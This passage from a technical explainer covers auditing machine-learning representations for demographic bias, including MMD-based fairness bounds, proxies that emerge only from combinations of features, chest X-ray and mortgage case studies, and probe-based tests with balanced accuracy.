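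Because EIPM is an average, it can be low even if a small group's distribution is far from everyone else's. Suppose the distribution for 5% of people is at an IPM of 0.4 from that of the other 95%, who all share one distribution. The IPM from the whole sample is then 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 for the small group and 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for the rest. The EIPM is 0.05 × 0.38 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.04. An auditor should therefore plot the distance at each value of S as well as reporting the average.

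### What a low EIPM guarantees about later predictions

A developer may share a fair representation with others, who will train their own heads on it. If the set V is rich enough and the EIPM is exactly zero, Z has the same distribution at every value of S, so demographic parity holds for any head.

In practice, the EIPM is never exactly zero, so Kong and colleagues also prove a limit for small positive values. They measure unfairness in predictions by generalised demographic parity (GDP), which is the average over S of the gap between the average prediction at that value and the average prediction overall. For a head f,

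GDP ≤ EIPM + 2c

where c is the largest difference between f and the closest function in V. If f is itself in V, then c is zero and the GDP can't exceed the EIPM. If f is L times a function in V, the limit is L × EIPM, so it becomes weaker for heads that react more sharply to small changes in Z.

An encoder can lower its MMD by shrinking its output. Suppose it gives 0 to every member of one group and 1 to everyone else. With σ = 1, the MMD is √(2 − 2e^(−1/2)), or about 0.89. If the encoder divides these values by 100, the MMD falls to 0.01, but a head that multiplies by 100 recovers the original values exactly. Kong and colleagues' training procedure discourages large weights, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. An auditor can guard against it by standardising Z before calculating the MMD.

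The limit also applies only to average scores, not approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.51. The GDP is 0.01, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.50 would reject everyone in the first group and accept everyone in the second. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for smooth heads, and a cut-off is a sudden jump.

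To cover less smooth heads, Park and colleagues use the ReLU-IPM, whose test functions are zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line. They prove that a small ReLU-IPM limits unfairness for a wider class of heads, but the limit weakens rapidly as the number of coordinates, d, grows. For a head with a bounded slope and no other smoothness requirement, the limit is a constant times the ReLU-IPM to the power 2/(d + 3). With 50 coordinates, a ReLU-IPM of 0.01 becomes 0.01^(2/53), or about 0.84, which guarantees almost nothing. A developer who knows what the representation is for would do better to measure the approval rates of the actual head.

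### Binning compared with smoothing

Kong and colleagues tested whether smoothing estimates the EIPM more accurately than sorting people into bins. They generated artificial data in which Z was a single coordinate with a known link to S, and drew 100 samples of 100 people at each of three link strengths. They compared two, three and four equal-sized bins with three values of the smoothing bandwidth γ, measured in standard deviations of S.

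The true values in the table below come from the paper's formulas, and the other columns give the typical error of each estimate (the root mean squared error).

| Correlation of Z with S | True EIPM | 2 bins | 3 bins | 4 bins | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 0.06 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| 0.28 | about 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
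| 0.36 | about 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

The best bandwidth beats the best number of bins in every row. But a bandwidth of 0.3 does worse than two bins in all three rows, and 0.7 does slightly worse in the last. Smoothing therefore improves on binning only if the auditor chooses γ well, which is harder in an audit than in a simulation with a known answer. The errors are also large relative to the true values, so an estimate from 100 people can't reliably distinguish a weak link from a moderate one.

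The advantage is greater when Z has more coordinates. With ten coordinates and 300 people, the typical error was 0.019 for two bins and 0.006 for γ = 0.7, but 0.045 for γ = 0.3. Kong and colleagues also tried estimating the full density of Z at each value of S, but with ten coordinates the error stayed at about 0.045 however many people they added. Their own method avoids this because it smooths only over S, and they prove that its error rate doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. At the best bandwidth, and ignoring logarithmic terms, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so ten times as many people reduce it by a factor of about 2.5.

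Smoothing also helped in training. Kong and colleagues trained other encoders with a penalty on the MMD between each bin and the whole sample. Adding bins stopped improving the results after ten for age in the Adult census data and after three for the Communities and Crime data. FREM did better in both cases.

### The Communities and Crime example

The Communities and Crime data describe 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict the crime rate from 121 inputs, and S is the Black share of a community's population. Kong and colleagues' encoder was a small neural network that produced 50 coordinates, and a head then calculated a weighted sum of them.

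To illustrate the bias in the inputs, they divided the communities into five groups at the quintiles of S and drew box plots of three features: the percentages of children in two-parent families, people below the poverty line, and housing that was occupied. The distributions clearly differed between the groups. They then plotted three randomly chosen coordinates of the trained representation in the same way, and the differences were smaller.

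This is the simplest form of the before-and-after comparison, but the evidence has several gaps. The researchers chose the inputs as representative examples of bias but chose the coordinates at random, so the two sets of plots are not quite comparable. Three coordinates are also a small sample. If ten of the 50 still differed between the groups, a random choice of three would miss all ten about half the time. There are also no matching plots for an ordinary encoder, which might have reduced some of the differences too.

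The plots are also a narrower test than the training, because they show only three marginal distributions, while FREM penalised differences in the joint distribution of all 50 coordinates. Successful training would produce matching box plots, but they would not prove that it had worked, since marginals can match while joint distributions differ.

Kong and colleagues also used the Rényi maximum correlation and mutual information to measure how strongly the predictions depended on S. The table includes an encoder they trained against an adversary. For the communities, performance is the mean absolute error of the predicted crime rate, so lower is better. For the Adult data, it is the share of people whose income bracket the model predicted correctly.

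| Data | Protected attribute | Encoder | Performance | Maximum correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | Black population share | Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 |
| Communities | Black population share | Adversary | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| Communities | Black population share | FREM | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| Adult | Age | Ordinary | 84.7% | 0.474 | 0.396 |
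| Adult | Age | FREM | 82.7% | 0.172 | 0.175 |

FREM removed most of the dependence in the communities data, and far more than the adversary did for the same loss of accuracy. The paper reports accuracy there as one minus the average error, so the fall from 0.904 to 0.851 means the error rose by 55%. Some loss is unavoidable, because poverty and family structure are linked to both crime and the racial make-up of communities in these data, and an encoder can't make Z independent of S without discarding part of that information. For the Adult data, the loss of accuracy and the reduction in dependence were both much smaller.

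All of these figures describe the predictions. The head calculates its prediction from Z, so Z contains at least as much information about S as the prediction does, and possibly much more. Kong and colleagues also plot the estimated mutual information between Z and S, which falls as λ increases. They checked the reliability of their estimator by resampling the test data 1,000 times, but only for predictions, which are single numbers. Estimating mutual information for a vector of 50 numbers is much harder, so the plots are better evidence of the direction of the change than of how much information about S remains in Z.

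### Two studies of chest X-rays

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues at Imperial College London applied a similar check to a much larger encoder. It was a foundation model, meaning one trained on a large and varied dataset so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Its developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They kept its weights private, so users could only submit images and receive the resulting features.

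For comparison, the researchers used a standard neural network trained to detect disease in CheXpert, a public dataset of chest X-rays. They ran the same CheXpert test images through both encoders. They resampled the images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, so that other differences between patients wouldn't distort the results. The sample had 1,000 patients from each of the Asian, Black and White groups.

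The researchers tested principal components rather than the original coordinates. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each patient's position along one of these directions is a principal component. The researchers used KS tests to compare the distributions of the first four components between men and women and between each pair of racial groups. They corrected the p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the tests are related.

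The first three components mainly captured disease. With four comparisons for each, there were 12 tests per encoder:

| Result for the first three components | Foundation model | CheXpert model |
|---|---|---|
| Significant differences by sex or race | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Share of the features' variation covered | 37% | 53% |

The contrast between the two models was clearest for sex. Men and women differed significantly on all four components of the foundation model and on none of the CheXpert model's. Some patients had several scans in the test set, which could have exaggerated the differences, so Glocker and colleagues repeated the analysis with one scan per patient and reached the same conclusions.

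They interpret the lower share of variation, 37%, as a sign that the foundation model encodes more information unrelated to disease. The tests also left 63% of that model's variation unexamined, compared with 47% for the other. The number of significant results doesn't measure how large the differences are. If half of the 3,000 patients were women, a KS distance of about 0.05 would be significant before correction. The published plots show clear shifts between men and women for the foundation model, but an auditor would want the distances as well as the p-values.

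The researchers then tested whether the differences coincided with unequal performance. They trained three classifiers on the foundation model's features and scored each by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, using a cut-off that gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%. The score for recognising scans with no sign of disease was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than each classifier's average across groups. The score for detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was 10.7% to 11.6% lower than that average for Black patients.

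The study does not establish that the differences in the features caused these losses. The CheXpert model was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, and its developers could adjust the whole network, whereas the foundation model's encoder was fixed. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages may explain part of the gap. They also could not trace the origin of the bias because they knew too little about the foundation model's training data, although more than 700,000 of the images reportedly came from India.

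### Coordinates have no fixed meaning

The method came from an earlier study of the CheXpert model. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that features inside a neural network "do not carry semantic information". A coordinate of Z has no meaning apart from the weights the head gives it.

A small example shows how arbitrary coordinates are. Suppose an encoder produces two coordinates, Z₁ and Z₂, and the head's prediction is simply Z₁. A different encoder could produce

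A = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and B = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

and its head could calculate (A + B)/√2, which is again Z₁. The two models make identical predictions for everyone and contain the same information. But if the groups differ only in Z₁, the single-feature check finds one strong difference in the first model and two weaker ones in the second.

With more coordinates, a difference between groups can almost disappear from the comparison of each coordinate. Suppose Z has 50 uncorrelated, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The groups' averages differ by 1 on one coordinate, which gives a KS distance of 0.38, and are equal on the others. If the encoder instead spreads the difference evenly over the 50 coordinates, each pair of averages differs by 1/√50, or 0.14, and each KS distance is about 0.06. An auditor would need more than 1,000 people in each group to detect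 a distance that small, even without correcting for 50 tests. Yet a head could recover the original coordinate by adding the 50 new ones and dividing by √50.

The MMD is the same in both versions because the kernel depends only on the distances between people's vectors, which don't change when the axes rotate. A penalty based on MMD therefore doesn't favor one set of axes over another, but the result of a coordinate-by-coordinate check depends heavily on which axes are used.

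Principal component analysis replaces the arbitrary axes with the directions along which the features vary most, but these directions are computed without using S. In the CheXpert model, Glocker and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women on any of the first four components. Yet a probe (a separate model trained to predict S from the frozen features) identified patients' sex with an AUC above 0.90, so the features encoded sex in directions that the four tests didn't cover.

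The researchers also trained a version of the network to predict sex and race as well as disease. Sex then dominated the first component and disease the second, while race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. An auditor who checked only the second component, because it best separated healthy patients from sick ones, would have found no significant difference by sex or race, even though the first component of the same patients' features differed greatly between men and women.

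It therefore makes sense to run the check on the encoder's own coordinates and again on all the principal components, including those that account for little variation, because a head can magnify small components. The auditor should calculate the components without using S and state which axes each result refers to. Two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which place similar records close together, are less suitable. Glocker and colleagues found group differences harder to see in them, partly because their orientation is somewhat arbitrary.

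## Why checks of single features miss bias carried by combinations

Features that each pass the single-feature check can still together form a complex proxy that reveals the protected attribute S. This can happen because the features interact, because their correlation differs between groups, or because many small differences add up.

### Features that reveal the group only together

X₁ and X₂ are the results of two fair coin tosses, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. S is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match.

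| X₁ | X₂ | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Half of the cases with S=1 have X₁=1, and so do half of the cases with S=0. The same is true of X₂. For each coin, the total variation distance between the two groups and the mutual information with S are therefore zero. A guess at S from one coin is right only half the time, but the two coins together determine S.

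In a lending version of this example, X₁ records whether an applicant rents or owns a home, and X₂ records whether they are paid weekly or monthly. In one group, all renters are paid weekly and all owners monthly. In the other, all renters are paid monthly and all owners weekly. If half of each group rents, both features pass the check. But a lender that approved only weekly-paid renters and monthly-paid owners would accept everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

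The construction works with any number of coins. Let S be 1 when an odd number of k coins land heads. Someone who sees k − 1 of the coins knows whether the count so far is odd or even, but the last coin is equally likely to change that or not, so S is still a fifty-fifty guess. An auditor could examine every set of k − 1 features and find no link to S, although all k together determine it. Examining sets of features also quickly becomes a lot of work, since 20 features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million sets of all sizes.

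Real data rarely cancel out so exactly. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, the total variation distance between the groups is about 0.19 for each coin. The check would find this moderate difference but greatly understate how much the groups differ when both coins are considered together.

Weerts and colleagues give a more realistic example, a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply for a job, and the two sexes have the same spread of ages. Of these applicants, 100 men and 60 women attended the school, and 40 of the men left before the change. The total variation distance between men and women on attendance is only 0.008. The Bayes factor of attendance for men is about 1.7, so the proxy test would not flag it at a threshold of 3, and age has no link to sex. But all 40 applicants who attended the school and are old enough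 to have left before the change are men.

Weerts and colleagues consider it inherently discriminatory to require both conditions, because only men can meet both. They add that it is not yet clear how wide a range of combinations the courts will consider.

An auditor who suspects this particular combination can merge the two columns into one, "attended a single-sex school", and check that instead. Knowing which columns to merge is harder. Weerts and colleagues mention location data, which some advertising systems record to the nearest metre. At that precision, latitude and longitude together can distinguish the men's and women's toilets in a building, or show that someone is in a place of worship, but either coordinate alone would reveal almost none of this.

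Testing whether a model uses a complex proxy is also harder. An auditor can test a single feature by changing its value and watching the output, but to test a combination, they first have to know which values correspond to which group. In a photograph, for example, skin colour depends on the colours and positions of many pixels. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed slightly, can show that a model is sensitive to a person's face, but not whether it is responding to skin colour or to something else in the same place. To find out, the auditor would need images that differ only in skin colour.

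### Correlations that differ between groups

Two numeric features can each have the same distribution in both groups but move together in one group and in opposite directions in the other. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are standard normal in each group, with a correlation of +0.9 in the first group and −0.9 in the second. Each feature's histogram would be the same in both groups, so every distance in the single-feature check would be zero.

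The product X₁X₂ gives the groups away. In the first group, most people are above average on both features or below average on both, which makes the product positive. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ,

P(X₁X₂ > 0) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The probability that the product of the two features is positive is 0.856 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.144 for ρ = −0.9. A rule that guesses the first group when the product is positive and the second when it is negative is therefore right about 86% of the time. Correlations this strong are unusual, but even with correlations of 0.3 and −0.3, the same rule is right about 60% of the time.

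Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the difference visible to the single-feature check. The new features are

A = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and B = (X₁ − X₂)/√2

The variance of A is 1 + ρ, which is 1.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The variance of B is 0.1 in the first group and 1.9 in the second. The total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of A is about 0.61. The result of checking single features depends on the choice of axes, as it does with the coordinates of a learned representation.

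The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for A is only 0.30, because no single cut-off captures the whole difference in spread.

### Many small differences

A model can also recover S without any interaction between features. Suppose 100 features are independent within each group and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages differ by 0.2 on every feature. The best guess at S from one feature is right 54% of the time. Even in the top tenth of values, the Bayes factor is only about 1.4. An auditor who flags only large differences would therefore pass every feature.

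When the features are added up, the groups' average totals differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10. The averages are therefore two standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them correctly classifies 84% of people. For k such features, the share classified correctly is Φ(0.1√k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

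If the groups are equally big and a lender approves the top half of applicants, ranking them by any one feature leads it to accept 54% of one group and 46% of the other. Ranking them by the total leads it to accept 84% and 16%.

These figures depend heavily on independence, because correlated features partly repeat one another. If every pair of features has correlation r within each group, the separation in standard deviations is

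0.2 · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Number of features | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 62% | 57% |

With a correlation of just 0.1, going from 100 features to 1,000 adds almost no information about S. The number of columns in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much information about S it contains.

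A person's online activity may contain many weak signals of group membership. Dwork and colleagues warned that membership may be "embedded holographically" in months or years of browsing history. If so, deleting a few revealing entries would leave most of the information in place.

### Matching in every direction

The Cramér–Wold theorem gives a condition that would rule out all three failures. It states that two groups have the same joint distribution if and only if every weighted sum of the features,

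a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

has the same distribution in both groups. Each set of weights is a direction in the space of features. The single-feature check covers only the k directions in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The proof uses the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(i(t₁X₁ + … + tₖXₖ)) over a group and completely determines the group's joint distribution. For any fixed values of t₁ to tₖ, this average depends only on the distribution of the weighted sum t₁X₁ + … + tₖXₖ. If every weighted sum has the same distribution in both groups, the characteristic functions are equal, so the joint distributions are too.

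In each of the three examples, a simple sum reveals the difference:

- The total of the two coins is always 1 when S=1, and either 0 or 2 when S=0.
- With opposite correlations, X₁ + X₂ varies much more in one group than in the other.
- With 100 small shifts, the totals are two standard deviations apart.

There are infinitely many directions, so nobody can check them all one by one. For jointly normal features, a finite number is enough, because the distributions of each feature and of the sum of each pair determine all the averages, variances and correlations. With 100 features, that takes 5,050 comparisons. Without an assumption of this kind, checking a finite list of directions can't guarantee that the groups' joint distributions match. Trying a few random directions doesn't help much either, because in the example with 100 small shifts, the groups typically differ by less than 0.2 standard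 deviations in a random direction, compared with 2 in the right one. Tests that compare all the features together avoid this search or automate it.

Equal averages are much easier to check. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so if the groups have equal averages on every feature, they also have equal averages on every weighted sum of the features. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that a linear model trained to predict S with a standard loss, such as logistic or squared-error loss, can do better than ignoring the features if and only if the groups' averages differ.

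Equalising the averages would therefore remove the 100 small shifts but would not affect the coins or the opposite correlations, where the averages are already equal. A model that can multiply features or split them into ranges would still recover S.

Even a linear model with a cut-off can treat two groups unequally when their averages are equal. In the correlation example, suppose a lender uses A as a credit score and approves everyone who scores above 1. The lender then approves 23% of the first group and less than 0.1% of the second, although the average score is zero in both.

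### Race in medical images

Doctors know of no reliable way to tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but in *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard neural networks to predict self-reported race from several kinds of scan. On three large collections of chest X-rays, their main network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The AUC was still at least 0.96 when they trained the network on one collection and tested it on another, so quirks of a single hospital's equipment are unlikely to explain the result.

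They then tried to predict race from the characteristics that seemed most likely to give it away.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The breast-density figures should be compared with predictions from mammograms rather than chest X-rays. The paper gives the AUC for mammograms as 0.84 in one place and 0.91 in another, but both are far above 0.61.

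The researchers could not trace the information about race to one part of the image. They divided each chest X-ray into nine equal patches. Whichever patch they blanked out, the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. When they kept only one patch, the AUC was at least 0.75 for eight of the nine. When they dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.94 or more. Models could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

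Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these characteristics and the dependencies among them might jointly explain the result, but they could not identify how. Their experiments do not distinguish interactions among the characteristics from separate effects that add up. They also did not compare the distributions of individual pixels, so a single-feature check might flag some pixels. But the summary measures an auditor would naturally check explain very little of the result.

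A network can pick up this information even when its task has nothing to do with race. A probe trained to predict race from the frozen features of a disease-detection network had an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the network's features could serve as a proxy for race, but not that its disease predictions depended on race.

### Removing the ten strongest proxies from mortgage data

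Gillis, in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), examined whether a lender can prevent proxy bias by deleting every feature strongly correlated with race. The data came from Boston mortgage applications and did not show who later defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults with a model of lenders' decisions, adjusted to match published default rates. Gillis then used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate each applicant's risk of default.

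The median predicted risk differed between white and non-white applicants even when race was not an input. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. It narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between applicants of any race.

Gillis attributes the remaining gap to how variables correlate and interact with one another, which their individual correlations with race do not capture. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. The eleventh and twelfth most correlated variables were still in the model and may have individually differed between the groups. The simulated defaults also derive from lenders' past decisions, so any discrimination in those decisions could have created part of the gap.

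A second test of combined features is more direct. Gillis reports that ordinary mortgage variables together predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than zip code areas did, although zip code is the textbook proxy for race. The printed AUCs contradict this (0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for the zip code areas), but they are probably swapped, because the text also describes the mortgage variables' curve as higher at nearly all cut-offs. The remaining variables also predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median (AUC 0.84) and the applicant's marital status (0.90).

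These results are a problem for rules based on checking inputs one at a time. In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a defence for lenders who could show that none of their algorithm's factors relied materially on substitutes or close proxies for protected classes. A lender using the two coins could have argued that neither was a proxy. The department left this defence out of its final rule in 2020. A model bill that Gillis discusses would go further by also restricting "combinations of data points" that are highly correlated with characteristics such as race, but enforcing it would require a way to find those combinations.

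### How much extra features reveal in practice

The claim that race can be predicted almost perfectly from enough features uses the same reasoning as the 100 small shifts. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* points out that the standard textbook version of this claim assumes the features are independent, and tests the claim on the health records of 5.2 million patients whose race was known.

The researchers first trained a random forest on 21 features derived from census and mortgage data about each patient's names and neighbourhood. They then added demographic details, language, smoking history, insurance, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, bringing the total to 1,232.

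The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect model. Precision is the share of people the model assigns to a group who actually belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members that the model finds.

| Measure | Names and neighbourhood | All features |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC, weighting patients equally | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| AUPRC, weighting racial groups equally | 0.585 | 0.621 |
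| Recall, White patients | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Recall, Asian patients | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Recall, Black patients | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Recall, American Indian and Alaska Native patients | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Adding more than 1,200 features barely improved the overall result, and the model still missed over half of the Black patients. The relative gain was larger for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose recall doubled, but only to 7%.

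Adding interactions (products of the name and neighbourhood inputs) to a logistic regression also helped little, raising the AUPRC from 0.508 to 0.515 when racial groups counted equally. The random forest reached 0.666 with the same inputs. The researchers attribute its higher score mainly to its ability to fit curved relationships.

These results are good evidence against assuming that a large dataset must reveal race, but they have two limitations for an auditor. Names and addresses are such strong proxies that they left little room for improvement, and many models never receive names. In a separate test without names or neighbourhoods, predictions improved as the researchers added features but never became as accurate as those from names and neighbourhoods alone.

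The selection of diagnosis codes is a subtler problem because it was itself a single-feature check. There were too many codes to use them all, so the researchers kept 1,000, chosen largely by each code's individual association with race. This would have discarded any codes that reveal race only in combination, so the researchers can't rule out that such combinations exist.

Results for other kinds of medical data are mixed. The same paper cites research in which models distinguished Black from White patients using clinical notes with an AUC of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians could not. It also cites a heart ultrasound study in which models could identify age and sex but could not reliably predict race.

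*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) provides another reassuring result, from police reports. California's rules for race-blind charging require redacting explicit mentions of race, skin tone and people's names. A redaction program called bc2 made race harder to predict, especially from reports that had contained a strong signal. The remaining signal was close to a baseline at which a prosecutor can make only a weakly informed guess about race. But the study measured that signal with logistic regressions, which miss interactions between features unless the analyst includes them as inputs.

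### Combinations of protected attributes

An audit can also miss a difference because it considers protected attributes separately. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and the following shares of each group work part-time:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Black | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

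Part-time work is equally common among Black and white people, and among men and women. A lender that rejected all part-time workers would satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex, but it would reject 30% of Black women, compared with 10% of Black men and 10% of white women. A representation whose distribution matches across races and across sexes can likewise differ between combinations of race and sex.

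Comparing every combination would reveal such differences. But with five racial categories, two sexes and four age bands, an auditor can define 89 groups by specifying one, two or all three attributes, and many of them will be very small.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed a search that does not have to examine every group. For a feature j and a subgroup g, they calculate

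FID(j, g) = |importance of j within g − importance of j in the whole dataset|

The importance score measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on the feature. The search looks for the subgroup with the largest gap, within size limits. It defines subgroups by weighted combinations of protected attributes, so a subgroup may consist mostly of male members of two racial groups.

Chang and colleagues tested the search on four datasets with several measures of importance. In about half of the cases, combinations of attributes produced larger gaps on new data than any single attribute did. The method measures how a model uses a feature rather than how the feature is distributed, so it could miss a complex proxy that the current model ignores.

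In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences mattered much more for predicting reoffending in a subgroup that made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African-American men. The model's accuracy was about 1% lower for this subgroup than overall, and its false-positive rate about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy there by 7% and cut the false-positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the prior-offence count from the original model moderately reduced the disparity but made its predictions noticeably worse. The separate model did better, but an organisation would need each person's race and sex to decide which model to apply. The law may not allow it to use them this way.

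## Testing all features or coordinates together

An auditor can train a model to predict the protected attribute S from all the inputs X, rather than listing suspicious combinations of features by hand. If the model predicts S better than chance for people outside the training data, the inputs contain a proxy, even if each feature passed its own check. The auditor then trains a probe to predict S from the representation Z and compares the two results.

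In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed testing whether the protected attribute S can be predicted from the other attributes together. They imagined an employer who keeps a hiring algorithm secret and an auditor who has only the applicants' data. If the auditor can't predict S from the other attributes, no algorithm that uses only those attributes can treat the groups very differently, so the auditor doesn't need to see the algorithm or judge the employer's intentions.

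### Running the probe

1. Take people whose records played no part in training the encoder, and split them into a training set and a test set for the probe. Keep all of one person's records in the same set.
2. Train a model to predict S from X, giving each protected group the same total weight.
3. Calculate its balanced accuracy on the test set. Resample the test people several hundred times to get a confidence interval.
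4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the ordinary encoder's Z and then with the fair encoder's Z, using the same people.
5. Do all of this with at least two kinds of model, such as logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees. Choose between them by cross-validation within the training set.

The equal weights in step 2 keep the probe from always predicting the majority group. Suppose 24% of people belong to a group, and some value of Z occurs in 90% of its members and 30% of everyone else. Among people with this value, only 49% belong to the group. A probe trained for plain accuracy would therefore predict "non-member" every time and be correct for 76% of people, the same accuracy it would have if Z contained no information. A probe with equal weights would use the value and reach a balanced accuracy of ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.80.

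Chance level for balanced accuracy is 1 divided by the number of groups. *FairSplit* (2026), which compares linear and neural-network probes on frozen representations, uses 50% for two groups, 33% for three and 25% for four.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If the probe classifies 80% of each group correctly and the test set has 500 people from each, the 95% interval is about 0.775 to 0.825. With 50 people from one group and 950 from the other, it is about 0.74 to 0.86. To compare X with Z, the auditor should calculate the difference between the two probes' scores in each resample, because both probes classify the same people and their errors partly cancel.

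*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* predicts S from the raw features, from an ordinary model's representation, and from the representation of a model trained to hide S. It also predicts Y from each of the three, to check that the training removed information about S specifically rather than degrading the representation overall.

The encoder computes Z from X, so Z can't contain more information about S than X does. If the probe scores higher on Z, the probe for X was too weak. This often happens with images and text, where the encoder has already extracted useful patterns.

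### What the score means

Let g be any yes-or-no decision based on Z. The people it accepts are those whose representation falls in some set A, so its demographic parity gap is

|P(Z in A | S=1) − P(Z in A | S=0)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the groups' distributions of Z is the largest value of this expression over all sets A, so no decision based on Z can have a gap above TV. Randomizing the decision can't raise the gap above TV either, because a randomized decision is an average of decisions that are each within the limit. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives the equivalent result that the distance between the groups' outputs can't exceed the distance between their representations.

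A probe's output is a yes-or-no decision, so its balanced accuracy (BA) is ½(1 + gap), as with a rule based on a single feature. Its gap is therefore 2 × BA − 1, which is 0.60 for a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A lender could produce that gap by approving everyone the probe assigns to one group. If the probe is equally accurate for both groups, the lender would approve 80% of that group and 20% of the other.

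The real model may have a much smaller gap, or none, if it doesn't use the information the probe found. It may also have a larger one, since a better probe might exist. *FARE* (2022) notes that only the best possible probe reaches BA = ½(1 + TV), so any actual probe shows only that TV is at least 2 × BA − 1.

With k groups, the corresponding figure is (k × BA − 1)/(k − 1). For each group, the probe correctly assigns some share of its members to it and wrongly assigns some share of each other group to it. The figure is the first share minus the average of the others, averaged over all k groups.

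Many studies report the AUC instead. If no cut-off on the probe's score produces a gap above t, the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. Turning this round, some cut-off must produce a gap of at least

1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.92 therefore guarantees a gap of at least 0.60.

These limits concern the difference between approval rates, whereas the four-fifths guideline concerns their ratio. Suppose a lender approves a share β of the less favoured group. To breach the guideline, it must approve at least 1.25β of the other group. That gap of β/4 would let someone predict S from the approvals with a balanced accuracy of ½ + β/8. Feldman and colleagues therefore rule out a breach if nobody can predict S that well. When β is 40%, the threshold is 0.55. When it is 4%, the threshold is 0.505, which is almost impossible to distinguish from chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017)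 makes the more general point that a balanced accuracy close to 0.5 never rules out an unacceptable ratio by itself. For very selective decisions, an auditor has to compare the actual approval rates.

### Tracing a positive result to its source

Once a probe has predicted S from X, the auditor can remove one feature, retrain the probe and see how far the score falls. Also removing features in pairs distinguishes cases like the three invented datasets in the table, which gives balanced accuracies. In the first dataset, postcode and nearest bank branch carry the same information about S. In the second, taken from the earlier example, housing and pay frequency reveal S only together. The third has 100 independent features that each differ slightly between the groups.

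| Removed | Postcode and branch | Housing and pay frequency | 100 small differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| One of the two features | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Both features | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

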